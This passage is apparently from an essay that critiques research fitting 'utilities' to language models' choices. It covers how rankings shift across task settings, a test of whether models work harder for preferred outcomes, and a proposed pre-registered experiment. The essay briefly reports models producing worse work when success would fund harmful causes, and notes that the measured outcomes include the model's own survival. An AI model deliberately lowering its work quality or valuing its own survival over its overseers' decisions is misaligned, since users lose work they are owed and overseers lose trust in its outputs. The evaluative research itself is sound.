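The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted changed little when the question was altered slightly, for example with typing errors. But a model in ordinary use is usually working on a task, which might affect its choices more. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) compared five settings. In four of them, the model had to choose between two outcomes as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The fifth had no task, as in Mazeika and colleagues' experiment.

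The researchers tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama, on 50 outcomes. Fourteen concerned human life, each being either one death averted or one year of life added in one of seven world regions. The others concerned money, animals, world events, the powers of AI systems and the model's own survival. Each model compared every pair of outcomes twenty times in each setting, ten times in each order, and could reason briefly before choosing. Each model gave 122,500 answers in total.

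The ranking of outcomes was nearly the same in every setting, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Both can be true because the 50 outcomes range from nuclear war to receiving a dollar, so a model can reorder similar outcomes without changing the overall correlation much.

Claims about national bias depend on comparisons between similar outcomes, and the rankings of similar outcomes were less stable. Among the human-life outcomes, the correlation between the two most different settings averaged 0.71 across the models, the lowest of the six categories. It was 0.96 for Claude but only 0.42 for Qwen. Claude was less consistent in other comparisons. It ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death in six of the seven regions when it was writing a school essay, but never did so when it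 had no task or was writing a news article or a Reddit post.

Trhlik and colleagues also calculated an exchange rate for every pair of outcomes in each of the five settings. For the median pair, the largest of the five rates was 2.47 times the smallest. For trades between money and human life, it was 1.89 times the smallest. Two settings typically differed by a smaller factor, about 1.55. Differences of this size would not turn a rate of ten to one into equality, but some pairs shifted far more. Averaged across the models, one pair in twenty shifted by a factor of 38 or more.

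However, these rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's, instead of finding the numbers of lives with equal utility. On a logarithmic curve, a small change in utility can mean a large change in lives. For example, if saving N lives has a utility of 1 + ln(N), a utility of 2 corresponds to 2.7 lives and a utility of 3 to 7.4, so the number of lives nearly triples when utility grows by half. The ratio is also unstable when the second utility is close to zero, which may account for some of the extreme shifts.

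Some of the variation is also noise. In a companion experiment, models compared countries on questions such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, the setting made a significant difference in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changes in temperature. These tests used the country comparisons, so they don't show how much of the 2.47 is noise.

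There is also a dispute about whose values a model expresses when it helps with a task. A ghostwriter might choose one story for a newspaper and another for a comedian without any change in their own values. Likewise, a model writing a Reddit post may choose what it expects a Reddit user to prefer. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its guess about what the user wants. They argue that this doesn't affect their conclusion, which is reasonable for safety testing. If a model recommends different trade-offs in an essay and a news article, a test in one setting can't guarantee its behaviour in the other, whatever the cause. But the cause matters a great deal when deciding whether the model has values.

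Mazeika and colleagues could answer that the question without a task comes closest to the model's own view. They also report that a model's utilities stayed stable at different points in long records of programming work. But a question without a task is also a setting, and one that is rare in practice. Trhlik and colleagues found that it was one of the two most unusual of the five settings (the other was Reddit), and that models reasoned in a formal, essay-like style there.

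### Working for a preferred outcome

Even a preference that stayed the same under every change of wording might have no effect beyond the questionnaire. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests this directly on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 Mini and Kimi K2.5. The researchers first fitted utilities to each model's choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies. These utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

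The researchers then gave the models four writing tasks: persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese to English. The prompt described each task as a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three other models compared the two pieces of work without knowing which outcome each prompt had offered.

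If the models had worked harder for outcomes they preferred, the panel should have favoured that work. Across 8,400 comparisons, it did so 51.2% of the time, with a confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The researchers used the same procedure to test other changes to the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | How often the panel preferred the changed version |
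|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in the model's role | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The effort row rules out the simplest explanations for this result, because it shows that the models could do better work and that the panel could recognise it. Even at the top of its confidence interval, the effect of a preferred outcome is 3.6 percentage points above chance, less than a seventh of the effect of asking for more effort. Larger gaps in utility didn't improve the work either, and the prospect of saving 1,000 people led to no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

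One defense of the fitted utilities is that the incentive may not have been convincing. A model might treat the sponsor as fiction, or doubt that a slightly better essay would change who won. The last row of the table is evidence against this, because the models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful. But the researchers chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the worse writing could be a milder form of refusal rather than a response to low utility. In three of the four domains, even the less preferred outcome saved lives, so a model could care about both outcomes and see no reason to do worse work for either.

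A person can also have firm values that don't affect the quality of their work. A translator who prefers one charity to another may still translate brochures equally well for both, out of professional habit. Training may give models a similar habit, since developers reward good answers whatever the topic. The null result is therefore strong evidence that fitted utilities don't act as general desires that make a model try harder whenever something it prefers is at stake. It is much weaker evidence that they don't guide a model asked to choose between outcomes.

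There is some evidence that models' preferences guide their choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* cites Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advising a donor is close to the question used to measure preferences, because the model again has to favour one cause over another. It also has practical consequences, since people may act on the advice.

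Mahajan and colleagues found a weaker connection between models' stated values and their choices. They put each model's ranking of the 16 values into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas, but this seldom brought its choices closer to the ranking, and it made the match worse for the Claude models. A model's general ranking of values can therefore be a poor guide to its choice in a particular case, even when the ranking is in its instructions.

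Mazeika and colleagues argue that preferences over hypothetical outcomes are worth studying even if nobody has seen a model act on them. If a person said they hated people from a certain country, we would worry before they hurt anyone. That is fair, but we would worry because such statements usually predict other behaviour, such as how the person would treat a job applicant from that country. Researchers have to establish that connection in models separately for each kind of behaviour. To support the claim about American and Japanese lives, they could ask a model to recommend how to divide a medical budget between hospitals in the two countries, and check whether its recommendations follow the fitted rate.

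### An experiment that could decide

No existing experiment combines the remedies for these problems, but one would be cheap to run. It could test the rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life by having a model choose between rescuing one person from Japan and various numbers of people from the United States. Some trials would offer only those two answers, and others would add "equal" and "it depends". The table shows what the competing accounts predict when neutral answers are available.

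| Account | 1 Japanese or 1 American | 1 Japanese or 2 Americans | 1 Japanese or 10 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Japanese life counts ten times as much | Japanese person | Japanese person | Equal |
| Lives count equally, and nationality only breaks ties | Equal | Americans | Americans |
| Slight national bias, weak response to numbers | Mostly neutral | Mostly neutral | Mostly neutral |
| The rate comes from the wording | Changes with the wording | Changes with the wording | Changes with the wording |

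The second account also predicts that the model will choose the Japanese person in the first column when it has only two answers. Comparing those trials with the neutral ones would show how much of the published ranking comes from breaking ties.

The experiment would need several wordings. One could present the rescues as news, as in the original, and another could state who dies. A third could put the model in charge of the only rescue team, and a fourth could make the choice part of a longer task. The researchers would ask every question with the options in both orders and publish the results for each order as well as the average. They would also vary the number of people from the same country to measure how much the number affects the choice. With two answer formats, four wordings, two orders and eight group sizes, a hundred answers to each question would come to 12,800, far fewer than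 Mazeika and colleagues collected from each model for their main test.

The researchers should also publish their predictions before collecting the data (pre-registration), which Khan and colleagues recommend because it is easy to find a format that gives a striking result. They could estimate the exchange rate from two of the wordings, then predict the model's choices under the other two and how it would divide the medical budget. They would have to define failure in advance, for example as a rate that differs by more than a factor of two between wordings. GPT-4o's rate would have failed that test in the informal rerun, where spelling out the deaths changed it more than threefold.
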